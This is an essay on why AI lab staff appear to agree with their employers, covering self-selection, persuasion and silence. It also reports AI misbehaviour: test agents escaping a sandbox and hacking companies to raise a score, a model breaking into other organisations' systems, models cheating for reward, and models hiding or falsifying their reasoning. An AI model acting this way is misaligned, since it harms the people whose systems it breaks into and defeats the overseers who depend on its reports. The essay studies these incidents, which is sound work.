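# Why staff at AI labs agree with their employers: self-selection, persuasion and silence

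## What is staff agreement at an AI lab, and what could explain it?

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their staff often appear to share their employer's view of AI and how to build it. Some may have held that view before they applied, others may have changed their minds because of what they saw inside, and others may disagree but keep it to themselves. How much their agreement counts as evidence depends heavily on how many people fall into each group.

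Insider agreement means that staff publicly take their lab's position on a stated question, or at least do not publicly dispute it. "Publicly" here means where the employer or the public can hear. Staff may privately believe something else.

### Agreement about what?

Arguments about lab staff mostly concern three questions: whether building frontier AI does more good than harm, whether the lab's safety work is adequate, and how fast AI will progress. Someone's answer to one of these questions is a poor predictor of their answers to the others.

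It is easy to confuse whether a lab's safety work is adequate with whether it is better than its rivals' work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades labs for a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, with Anthropic first overall. An Anthropic employee could think that grade fair and still think the best safety work in the industry is far from adequate.

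At least one senior employee seems to hold something like this view. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but had locked themselves into a race because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

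Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Hubinger also said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Coxon and Hubinger therefore agree about the danger and the lack of a solution, but Coxon left while Hubinger still runs the team. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is a similar case. He wrote that same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

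People who seem to disagree about whether a lab does good or harm may just be comparing it with different alternatives. The forum writer vals tutor, who has worked on AI safety since 2022, argues that Anthropic should be compared with a world where OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field without it, because a world with no frontier AI was never an option. Even by that comparison, vals tutor remains "Uncertain" whether Anthropic has done net good. An Anthropic employee who works on making the models more capable wrote in a forum discussion that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The same person thinks the job is probably good on net, because it is valuable for Anthropic in particular to have influence. This employee agrees with Anthropic that it should build, given that others will, but disagrees fairly emphatically on whether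 anybody should be building at this pace.

How quickly people expect AI to advance can shape their other views about it. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion said dangerous superintelligence was probably the top threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades was tiny, and felt good about accelerating the technology. The employee might not feel that way if they expected dangerous superintelligence twenty years sooner.

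Whether staff agree with their lab also depends on what the lab's position is. Staff sometimes press their employers publicly, as in the letter on military uses of AI covered in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. More than 1,200 lab employees also signed a petition asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, but signing it is hard to count as dissent. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI's chief executive said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

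### Three explanations

Self-selection produces agreement when people who already hold a lab's views apply, get the job and stay. At Anthropic, for example, every candidate sits a culture interview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one applicant had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another candidate wrote anonymously on a workplace site that they had said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. Other applicants remember a milder question about safety and revenue, and two former employees said there was no such question in earlier years. An interview like this could select for people who believe in the mission, but also for people who have worked out what to say. Some candidates now pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at top AI companies.

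Persuasion by evidence is a sincere change of view caused by facts or arguments that a person encounters inside the lab. An employee might see an unreleased model do something that outsiders still think is years away, or hear a better case for the lab's strategy than the company has ever published. Such evidence can also lead staff to disagree with their employer. In 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, and Nolan reports that the incidents spooked many researchers within the labs. A sincere change of view can also come from motivated belief, in which pay, role or loyalty, rather than evidence, causes the change.

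Chilling is when employees still disagree but keep quiet because they expect speaking up to hurt them. A stronger form is preference falsification, in which people publicly state a view they do not hold because of social or material pressure. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argue from the premise that many worried people inside the labs would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) to the present race, and urge them to say so publicly. If they are right about how many there are, much of the apparent agreement at the labs is disagreement that people have not voiced.

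Self-selection, persuasion and silence can all affect one person's stated view on one question. Take an invented engineer, Dana, and the question of whether building frontier AI does more good than harm. Suppose similar engineers elsewhere typically put the chance of "more good" at 50%. Dana puts it at 65% and applies to the lab partly for that reason. During a year at the lab, Dana sees some impressive test results, hears a colleague's careful argument about what would happen if the lab dropped out of the race, and moves to 75%. But on a conference panel, Dana talks like someone at 95%, because voicing the remaining doubts would irritate a manager and might prevent a promotion. The audience hears someone 45 points more confident than the typical engineer. Of those points, 15 come from self-selection, 10 from persuasion and 20 from silence. The audience can't separate the three effects, and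 Dana may not be able to separate them fully either.

Real observations are just as ambiguous. Nolan reports that after Coxon's resignation, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Perhaps senior people know more, and what they know is worrying. Perhaps they joined earlier, when applicants were more worried to begin with. Or junior staff may worry just as much but feel less free to say so. Marks's remark fits all three explanations, and he was not trying to choose between them.

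### An exchange about joining Anthropic

In August 2026, someone considering a job at Anthropic proposed a similar division on a discussion forum. They wrote that whether an employee holds the company's characteristic views depends on who wanted to work there, on discussions with colleagues that change the employee's mind, and on systematic pressures, such as a selfish wish to keep their income. The writer predicted that if they joined and people found their views surprisingly Anthropic-like a year later, the cause would mostly be selection and discussion. They thought that discussion was common and broadly good, but that pressure was mostly bad and that most people should be assumed susceptible to it by default. The writer claimed to be an exception because of their history of independence and selflessness, and advised people without such a history against taking the same path.

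A critic replied that people who think they are special and can resist groupthink are often wrong. More interestingly, the critic argued that if selection and pressure have already shaped most of the staff, they have also shaped which opinions the staff pass on. A newcomer who resists every direct pull of money and status will still be influenced by them through colleagues.

Suppose a fair survey of the arguments about a safety plan would find ten in favour and ten against. A newcomer's colleagues are honest and clever, but they either found the favourable arguments convincing or had reasons not to dwell on the others. Over a year of lunches, they mention all ten arguments in favour and only three against. The newcomer weighs these thirteen correctly but still ends up too confident in the plan. Nobody lied or felt any pressure that year, though the colleagues may have felt some earlier.

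The two therefore disagree about whether discussion inside a lab is a reasonably fair sample of the arguments. The prospective employee assumed that it more or less is. The critic described a mechanism that could make it unrepresentative, but did not measure how large the effect is. The same mechanism applies to any community that people join because they agree with it, including the forums where critics of the labs gather. The critic added that lab workers increasingly delegate their thinking to AI systems, so a newcomer might absorb a model's opinions from colleagues who present them as their own. The prospective employee called the questions helpful but declined to analyse their own case further.

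Pay can influence people without their noticing. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes applying for several jobs, including one on the safety team at Google DeepMind. As a precaution that didn't seem necessary, Bailey made a promise to several close friends or relatives to give away all the extra pay that such a job would bring over a less lucrative one. Almost at once, the job became much less appealing. Bailey had no offer at the time, already lived well below their means, and had never noticed being influenced by the money.

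This is one person's introspection, and one reader suggested another cause, that picturing large donations may feel like a loss in a way that never having had the money does not. If Bailey's own reading is right, it also complicates the prospective employee's scheme, because the pay was affecting which job Bailey wanted before any employer could affect what Bailey believed. Pressure can help decide who applies, and from outside this looks like selection.

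### Splitting the gap into four parts

For a whole company, the explanations come apart more cleanly with a little arithmetic. Fix one lab and one question, and define five shares:

- B is the share who agree in a comparison group outside the lab.
- H is the share of all the lab's hires, past and present, who agreed when they joined.
- K is that same share, agreement on joining, among the hires who still work there.
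- P is the share of current staff who privately agree now.
- S is the share of current staff who appear to agree publicly.

What an outsider notices is the gap between S and B. It splits as follows:

S − B = (H − B) + (K − H) + (P − K) + (S − P)

The identity always holds because H, K and P cancel. H − B is the contribution of hiring. K − H is the contribution of departures, and is positive when people who disagreed on arrival leave at a higher rate than people who agreed. Together, these two terms measure self-selection. P − K is the net effect of people changing their minds after joining, which includes both persuasion by evidence and motivated belief. S − P is withheld disagreement, which includes chilling.

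At each of three invented labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, 90% of staff appear to agree with the company, against 50% in the comparison group. The gap to explain at each lab is therefore 40 percentage points.

| Lab | H | K | P | Hiring (H − B) | Departures (K − H) | Changed minds (P − K) | Withheld disagreement (S − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 85% | 88% | 88% | 35 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
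| Birch | 55% | 57% | 88% | 5 | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| Cedar | 55% | 57% | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

Alder hired people who already agreed. Its staff may well be right, but their agreement adds little to what they thought before they joined. Birch hired a fairly ordinary group, and most of the doubters came to agree, which is much more impressive if they changed their minds because of evidence than because of their stock options. At Cedar, 40% of the staff privately disagree but only 10% appear to, so at least three in four dissenters pass for supporters. S is 90 and B is 50 in all three cases, so an outsider who knows only those two figures can't tell the labs apart, even with a more precise estimate of S.

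The departures term is perhaps the least intuitive, so an example with head counts may help. Suppose Alder has hired 1,000 people over the years, 850 of whom agreed when they joined. Of those 850, 704 are still there, as are 96 of the other 150. This means 88% of the 800 current staff agreed when they joined, compared with 85% of everyone hired. About 83% of those who agreed stayed, compared with 64% of the rest, but this large gap raises the overall share by only three points because so few of the people hired did not agree. The term can also be negative. If the people who believed most strongly in a lab's founding mission are the ones who give up on it and leave, K falls below H.

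All these figures are net. Alder's zero for changed minds could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that a tenth of the staff came to agree with the company while another tenth stopped agreeing. The split also doesn't fully identify causes. If the forum critic is right, some of Birch's 31 points exist only because of who else Birch had hired and what those people had reasons to believe, but the calculation counts all 31 as changed minds.

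### Compared with whom, and counting what?

The result depends on which comparison group is chosen for B. Suppose the group is people who have worked on AI safety for years, and 80% of them agree with Alder. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, and the contribution of hiring falls from 35 to 5. If the group is instead a general public where only 30% agree, hiring contributes 55 points out of 60. Alder itself and the other three terms are the same in each case.

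Hubinger's estimate shows the same sensitivity. A figure above 10% for human extinction within a decade looks less like the product of a peculiar workplace when compared, as Nolan does, with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. The comparison is loose, since Hubinger's figure covers only the next ten years, the survey is four years old, and its answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

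The best comparison group depends on the question. The public is the right group for finding out how unrepresentative lab staff are of the people their products will affect. People who could have had the job and did not take it, such as candidates who turned down an offer, would be a better group for finding out how working at a lab affects someone. It would also help to ask both groups on the same dates. Staff who joined in 2023 have since watched three years of rapid progress in AI, as has everybody else, and P − K includes any change of mind that would have happened anyway.

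Silence can also count as agreement, because insider agreement, as defined above, includes people who merely fail to object. Most employees of most companies never comment publicly on their employer's strategy. If 200 of a lab's 1,000 staff have publicly backed the company's position, 100 have disputed it and 700 have said nothing, S is 90% when silence counts as agreement. It is 20% when only explicit support counts, and 67% among those who have spoken. Reporting the 90% figure without explaining how it was calculated greatly overstates the agreement.

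Some staff may stay silent because they have no opinion, rather than because they are afraid. An OpenAI employee has argued in a forum discussion that most people at a lab see their work as just a job and have no strong beliefs about where it is heading. Suppose that of the 700 silent staff, 250 privately agree with the company, 300 disagree and 150 have no opinion, and that everyone who spoke was sincere. Then P is 45% and S − P is 45 points, of which 30 come from withheld disagreement and 15 from people with no opinion. Colleagues, like outsiders, can mistake silence for agreement. Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most members of a group privately disagree with a norm but each believes the others accept it.

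Of the five shares, outsiders can observe S directly but only roughly, and can estimate B by polling. Measuring H and K requires a record of what people thought when they joined, preferably one the hiring manager never saw. Measuring P requires asking staff in a way that protects them, either anonymously or with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without revealing who does. AIWI, a group that studies how staff at AI companies raise concerns, has opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, mainly about their experience of how risk is managed. To reassure respondents, AIWI has promised not to compare or rank the companies, so even if many staff respond, the results would average Alder, Birch and Cedar together.

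## How much do staff agree before they are hired, and who leaves?

No frontier lab has published data on what its staff believed when they joined, so nobody outside the labs can calculate H or K for a real company. The evidence on self-selection comes from accounts of how labs hire, research on other workplaces, and a study of economics students that separated the effect of selection from the effect of teaching.

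Most of the workplace research tests a model that the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987. In his model, people apply to organisations that suit them (attraction), organisations pick applicants who suit them (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Schneider argued that these stages make an organisation's members more alike over time. His "selection" means only the employer's choice, whereas self-selection covers all three stages. Attraction and selection produce the hiring term, H − B, and attrition produces the departures term, K − H.

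Mild preferences at each stage of hiring can together produce a lot of agreement. At Alder, the first of the three invented labs, 85% of hires agreed with the company when they joined, versus 50% of the comparison group. This could happen without a strict ideological test if people who agree were twice as likely as others to apply, 1.5 times as likely to get a referral that leads to an interview, 1.5 times as likely to pass it, and 1.25 times as likely to accept an offer. The odds that a candidate agrees would start at 1 to 1 and multiply at each step, reaching about 5.6 to 1 (2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.25), or 85%. The interview alone would have raised agreement only from 50% to 60%.

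### Who applies, who gets in and who accepts

In a comment on the forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, leogao, the OpenAI employee who described most lab work as just a job, guesses that many people who take extinction risk from AI seriously refuse to join OpenAI. leogao also thinks the vast majority of people at OpenAI do not consider the risk serious. If both guesses are right, OpenAI's staff are calm about the risk partly because worried people never applied.

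Anthropic drew many of its early staff from effective altruism, a community that already shared its premises. The movement tries to work out, using evidence and reason, how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the 43rd person to sign the movement's best-known giving pledge. He once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's largest funders. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Two of the movement's biggest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. The movement's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, has recommended jobs at Anthropic to engineers.

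Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. An Anthropic employee who does identify with it gave what is probably a fairer summary, writing that Anthropic is vastly closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but vastly further from it than the movement's own organisations. None of this shows what share of today's staff came from the movement, though it has probably fallen as the company has grown.

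Anthropic's culture interview then screens applicants. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic面试流程曝光* (2026) cites Daniela Amodei as saying that the company has held such interviews since its first day. Besides answering the question about the share price, candidates have to describe a moral dilemma they faced and how they handled it. The interviewer can come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical round, according to the business site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026). The same article reports that well-argued criticism of the company helps a candidate a lot, while people whose worries about AI are limited to product flaws rarely pass.

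If that description is accurate, the interview selects much more strongly for the belief that AI is dangerous than for the belief that Anthropic is handling the danger well. Plenty of people with doubts like Hubinger's would pass. Agreement among Anthropic's staff that AI is dangerous would also be rather uninformative, because the company checked for that belief before hiring them.

Amodei has said that Anthropic turns away many very talented people who lack the other qualities it wants. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026) reports that he credits this policy for how long staff stay, and that two people who left came back within two weeks and apologised. He has an obvious interest in describing the culture this way, and he seems less sure of it in private, as a source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

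Google has publicised a different change to its hiring. It now lets candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews, to see how well they work with AI. This reveals little about whether Google DeepMind also screens for views on safety, and a lab can screen for views without meaning to. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical project with a 10% chance of destroying the world, and people whose estimates of that chance vary at random around the truth. Suppose five equally able candidates put it at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. If only the first two are comfortable taking the job, the average estimate among staff is 4%, less than half the true risk, even though every employee is sincere. A vague test of "culture fit" could have the same effect without the company asking about risk at all.

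Candidates also select themselves when they decide whether to accept an offer. Anthropic does not negotiate pay, 凤凰网 reports, which should put off some people who care mainly about money, but its stock market flotation made millionaires of hundreds of people, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026). Fore also reports that Amodei asks new hires to tell the rival companies they rejected why they did so. That suggests at least some of them have a reason for preferring Anthropic before their first day, although the reason they give at a new boss's request may not be what they privately think.

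### Do organisations really become more uniform?

Research gives Schneider's model mixed support. In the largest early test, *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues studied about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that managers' personalities differed reliably between organisations.

Differences between organisations do not show that people within each one are alike, however. If extraversion averages 40 out of 100 at one company and 60 at another, both may still employ very introverted and very extraverted people. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) made this criticism of earlier work and added that measuring staff only once can't reveal a process that takes years. It measured staff at several points in time and found that they did become more alike, to varying degrees. Employers' choice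 of whom to hire contributed most to uniformity within organisations, while people's choice of where to apply contributed most to the differences between them.

Other results fit the model less well. *Testing the homogeneity hypothesis of personality* found that agreement in personality profiles was only 10–39% within organisations, compared with 30–63% within industries and 56–68% within countries. So colleagues may resemble one another largely because they do the same kind of work in the same country, which is another reason to choose the comparison group carefully. *Do People Make the Place?* studied people who had job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other only in their need for achievement, and not in any other need measured.

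The effects can also be very small. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, followed German workers from 2005 to 2017 and calculated how far apart each pair was on five personality traits. In 2005 the average distance was 23.43 for all pairs and 22.83 for pairs in the same occupation. People with similar personalities entered similar occupations, and people in similar occupations became slightly more alike while they stayed. Those whose personalities fit their occupation less well were slightly more likely to leave. Workers who stayed in an occupation over the first four years had started out an average of 22.85 apart from one another and 22.90 apart from those who left.

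Nearly all of this research measures personality, which doesn't determine a person's opinions about AI. Labs may sort people by opinion much more sharply than ordinary firms sort them by personality, because opinions about AI are easy to state, and at least one lab asks about them. The personality studies mainly show that letting people choose their employers doesn't guarantee a uniform staff.

### Who leaves

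Politics is a closer parallel, since it involves opinions that colleagues can argue about. Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura used 12 years of voter registrations to study executives at 1,500 leading American firms (Boston College, 2023). Executive teams became more like-minded as people who did not share the majority's politics left. However, Bermiss and McDonald, who used political donations to study private equity firms, found a different pattern for liberals and conservatives. McCombs School of Business' *Political Misfits in the Workplace* reports that conservatives who were out of step with their firm left much faster, while liberals who were out of step were less likely to leave.

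leogao guesses that people at OpenAI who care a lot about extinction risk often become very stressed and leave largely for that reason. leogao could name only one colleague who had arguably lost their job for acting on such beliefs, and said that most of the others who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Another commenter replied that if worried people avoid a company and those already there feel sidelined, the obvious reading is that the company filtered them out. Whether anyone intended this filtering matters a great deal for judging OpenAI's management, but it doesn't affect K.

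The number of people who leave limits how much departures can change agreement among staff. 虎嗅网 puts Anthropic's two-year retention at 80%, the highest among its competitors. The article gives no source, but the figure appears to come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which would make it an investor's estimate rather than company data. If the figure is right, 20% of a group of hires would leave within two years. If 70% of the group agreed with the company when they joined and everyone who left had disagreed, agreement among those remaining would be 87.5%, the most that departures could produce. If people who disagreed were instead twice as likely to leave as people who agreed, agreement would rise only to 74%.

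The effect grows over longer periods, but fast-growing labs have few long-serving staff. leogao says OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year, and that recruits from Google and Amazon cluster together and keep their old companies' culture. When a company doubles in a year, at least half its staff are new, so how much its staff agree with it overall depends far more on who it has just hired than on who has left.

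### The split between OpenAI and Anthropic

Departures change the balance of opinion at a lab most when many people with the same disagreement leave together. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. It is not known how many people were on each side.

Suppose a company has 100 staff, 20 of whom think it is moving too fast. Fifteen of those 20 leave to start a rival and take one friend from the majority with them. The share who hold that view falls from 20% to 6% at the old company and is 94% at the new one. Before the split, two colleagues chosen at random had about a one in three chance of disagreeing on the question. Afterwards the chance is about one in nine at the old company and one in eight at the new one. The split has made opinion within each company much more uniform and created an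 88-point gap between them without anyone changing their mind.

When a company splits, people sort themselves only by what they disagree about. Several of the founders who left OpenAI to start Anthropic had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that came before ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Dario Amodei argued at OpenAI for making language models bigger as fast as possible while holding back their release. The founders still believed in ever larger models when they left, so sorting over safety can't explain why people at both companies went on sharing that belief.

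*Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* examined 1,125 American startups and found that people were more likely to start companies with others who shared their politics, even after allowing for age, gender, location and industry. Startups with politically mixed founders were also more likely to shut down, so the companies that survive long enough to be studied may be more politically uniform than all those that were founded.

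After a split, each company's reputation can keep attracting people who share its views. 虎嗅网 reports that engineers are eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, a figure that probably also comes from SignalFire. Much of this flow may reflect Anthropic's growth and pay rather than safety-minded people choosing a safety-minded company, because the same article gives a ratio of 11 for Google DeepMind, which had no such split with Anthropic.

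### Economics students

Economics students tend to give less to shared causes than other students. As with agreement among lab staff, the difference could come from who joins or from what happens to them afterwards. In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) tried to find out which explanation applied at the University of Washington.

Whenever students there registered for classes between 1999 and 2002, they could donate $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied on fees and financial aid. The university's records covered 8,743 students and showed what each was studying, when they took any economics classes, and whether they donated each quarter. *The Dismal Education* (Bauman 2011) reports that about 5% of economics majors donated to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. The figures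 for Affordable Tuition Now were 10% and almost 15%.

Measuring students' giving before and after their first economics class helps separate the effect of the class from the effect of who enrols. If future economics majors already give less before the class, the class can't have caused that difference. If a student's giving drops after the class by more than it does for similar students who did not take one, the kind of person who enrols can't explain the drop, because it is the same person before and after. Comparing this year's new students with this year's final-year students would be easier, but some of the final-year students' original classmates will have dropped out or switched subject, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

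Bauman and Rose found evidence of both self-selection and persuasion among students. Economics majors were less generous from the outset, and taking economics classes did not significantly reduce their giving. Students of other subjects gave less after taking an economics class. If labs work the same way, staff who joined for the salary or the engineering are the most likely to change their minds, while those who already agreed with their employer stay as they were.

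Critics objected that refusing to fund an activist group is not necessarily selfish. Bauman's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here* (2011) quotes the paper's concession that classes might reduce donations to WashPIRG because students become better educated. The study's design can show when people changed, but not whether they changed for the better. Bauman also suggests that the majors may have absorbed their economics at school, before the study began. Many lab recruits have likewise read their future employer's arguments for years, so some of what looks like selection on the first day could be the result of earlier persuasion.

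Bauman's review *Are economists selfish?* shows that other studies disagree about the balance between self-selection and training. In one experiment, economics students were more willing than others to take a bribe for recommending a plumber, and the researchers attributed this to self-selection. Other researchers used surveys of charitable giving and a cooperation game, and concluded that training was partly responsible. *Economics students*, by Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde, suggests that these findings may be compatible, because preferences influence who chooses economics, while the teaching changes students' beliefs about how other people behave. An AI lab might similarly attract people who already care about safety, or about building things, and then convince them that rivals would race ahead whatever the lab did.

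Selection can also matter less than how work changes people. *Attraction-Selection and Socialization of Work Values* (Choi and Chung, 2017) followed young Americans into work and found little evidence that their values predicted who took jobs in public schools. People came to care more about money and job security once they were working.

### What selection predicts at a lab

If selection explains most of the agreement at a lab, new hires should agree with the company on their first day about as much as other employees do, and each employee's views should change little over time. Differences between labs should also match differences between their applicants. For example, if Anthropic's staff are 30 points more worried than OpenAI's, the people about to start at each company should already be roughly 30 points apart.

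Comparing new staff with veterans at a single moment is a poor way to test whether people who disagree leave. Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, found that personality varied less among longer-serving employees, but that could be because misfits had left, because people had changed, or because earlier recruits were more alike.

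A survey after three months might come too late to catch what people believed on arrival. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), summarising a *Washington Post* report, says Amodei leads his staff through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. A better test would be to survey people after they accept an offer but before they start work, keep the answers from the employer, and survey them again a year or two later, including any who had left. It would be especially useful to include people with offers from two labs, as *Do People Make the Place?* did for ordinary employers. Anthropic's interview notes probably contain some evidence of what people believed before they joined, but they record what candidates said while trying to get a job.

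Even if selection explained nearly all of the agreement, staff might still have good reasons for their views. Some people join a lab because they have weighed the arguments and found its case convincing. For example, Carlsmith (2025) set out his thinking about the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* before he started there. Such agreement reflects evidence from before the job, much of which outsiders can also examine.

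Agreement inside the lab is also a bad guide to how strong that evidence was. Suppose 1,000 capable researchers study the case for working at a lab, 300 find it convincing, and the lab hires 100 of those 300. All 100 agree with the company. If 900 had found it convincing, the lab would still have hired 100 people who all agreed. Three times as many researchers were convinced in the second case, but nobody could discover that by talking to the staff. They would have to ask the researchers who considered the same arguments and did not apply.

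## Does inside information change minds?

After joining a frontier lab, staff learn some things that never reach the public. They can use models months before release, and some that the company never releases. They may see test results that are too sensitive or too unflattering to publish, and hear about incidents while colleagues are still investigating them. Some read the safety plans for the next model, or watch managers choose between a safety concern and a deadline.

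Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document that the company published in August with some parts removed, gives an idea of the range of inside information. It covers how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models, confines them, and reviews them before staff may use them. It also covers an unreleased model, "Model 2", which Anthropic rated slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights some less comfortable entries, including AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

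Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Few employees see all of this. Someone who works on billing may know little more about the next model than a subscriber does, and even the people responsible for safety can miss evidence in their own files. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Those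 transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, that apparently none of Anthropic's staff had known about.

If inside information persuades staff, their views should change after particular incidents or disclosures, sometimes in a direction their employer would dislike. Outsiders who get the same access should change their views too. When insiders' and outsiders' predictions differ, the insiders should be right more often.

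### Staff who become more worried

A change of view that is awkward for the employer is especially informative, because pay and loyalty would normally push the other way.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been a leading advocate of faster AI development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a test. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said that the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Pausing training is expensive, so OpenAI did more than express concern. But the public also learned about the breach, so Altman's reaction is better evidence that incidents in general change minds than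 that secret incidents do.

Dario Amodei has cited evidence that was internal when Anthropic acted on it. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the company keeps strong biological safeguards, at a commercial cost, because of worrying results in "uplift" trials. These trials measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. He also cited attempts to misuse the models for bioweapons, which Anthropic had blocked. Amodei was defending his company's record. He had also worried about AI for years before the trials, so they may have changed Anthropic's response to the risk more than his beliefs.

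Anthropic has also changed its official position, raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" between its February and August risk reports. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report, the company disclosed that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, partly because its models had outgrown its best tests.

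Mills (2026) gives the most direct account of worried staff in *AI employees sound alarm*, which Axios published on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Multiple employees of frontier labs also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

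The reasons the sources gave suggest that evidence may have persuaded them. They said recent advances had shocked researchers, which implies the researchers had expected something else. Labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

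In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed a recent model's training to allow more security work.

The article names none of its sources, and some of the people Mills spoke to about these debates were outside the companies. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources are current employees, how they divide between the two labs, or what any of them believed a year earlier. That last omission matters a great deal at Anthropic, because the company's culture interview appears to favour people who already think AI is dangerous, so some of these employees may have arrived worried.

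Warnings from labs can also serve the labs' interests. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, notes that critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of using these warnings to market themselves, shift blame or shape regulation in their favour. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.) Claiming that a model is too powerful to release, for example, also promotes the model. It is harder to see what a company gains when its employees tell a reporter that its executives are out of touch.

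Such a warning should change an outsider's mind less if staff would often give it even when nothing was wrong. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an unreleased model is seriously unsafe, and asks one randomly chosen employee, who can answer anonymously. If 40% of staff would warn about an unsafe model and 10% about a safe one, a warning is four times as likely when the model is unsafe, and should raise the outsider's estimate to 80%. A reassurance is weaker evidence if staff would often give it about an unsafe model too. If 90% would reassure the outsider about a safe model and 60% about an unsafe one, a reassurance should lower the estimate only from 50% to 40%.

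But reporters don't choose employees at random. At a lab with 1,000 staff, the same figures imply that 400 people would be willing to give a warning if the model is unsafe, and 100 if it is safe. A persistent reporter could find two dozen in either case. Mills's article therefore shows that some employees at both companies are seriously alarmed, and that some of their alarm is about particular models, but it can't show how common the alarm is or whether most of it is new.

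### Giving outsiders the same access

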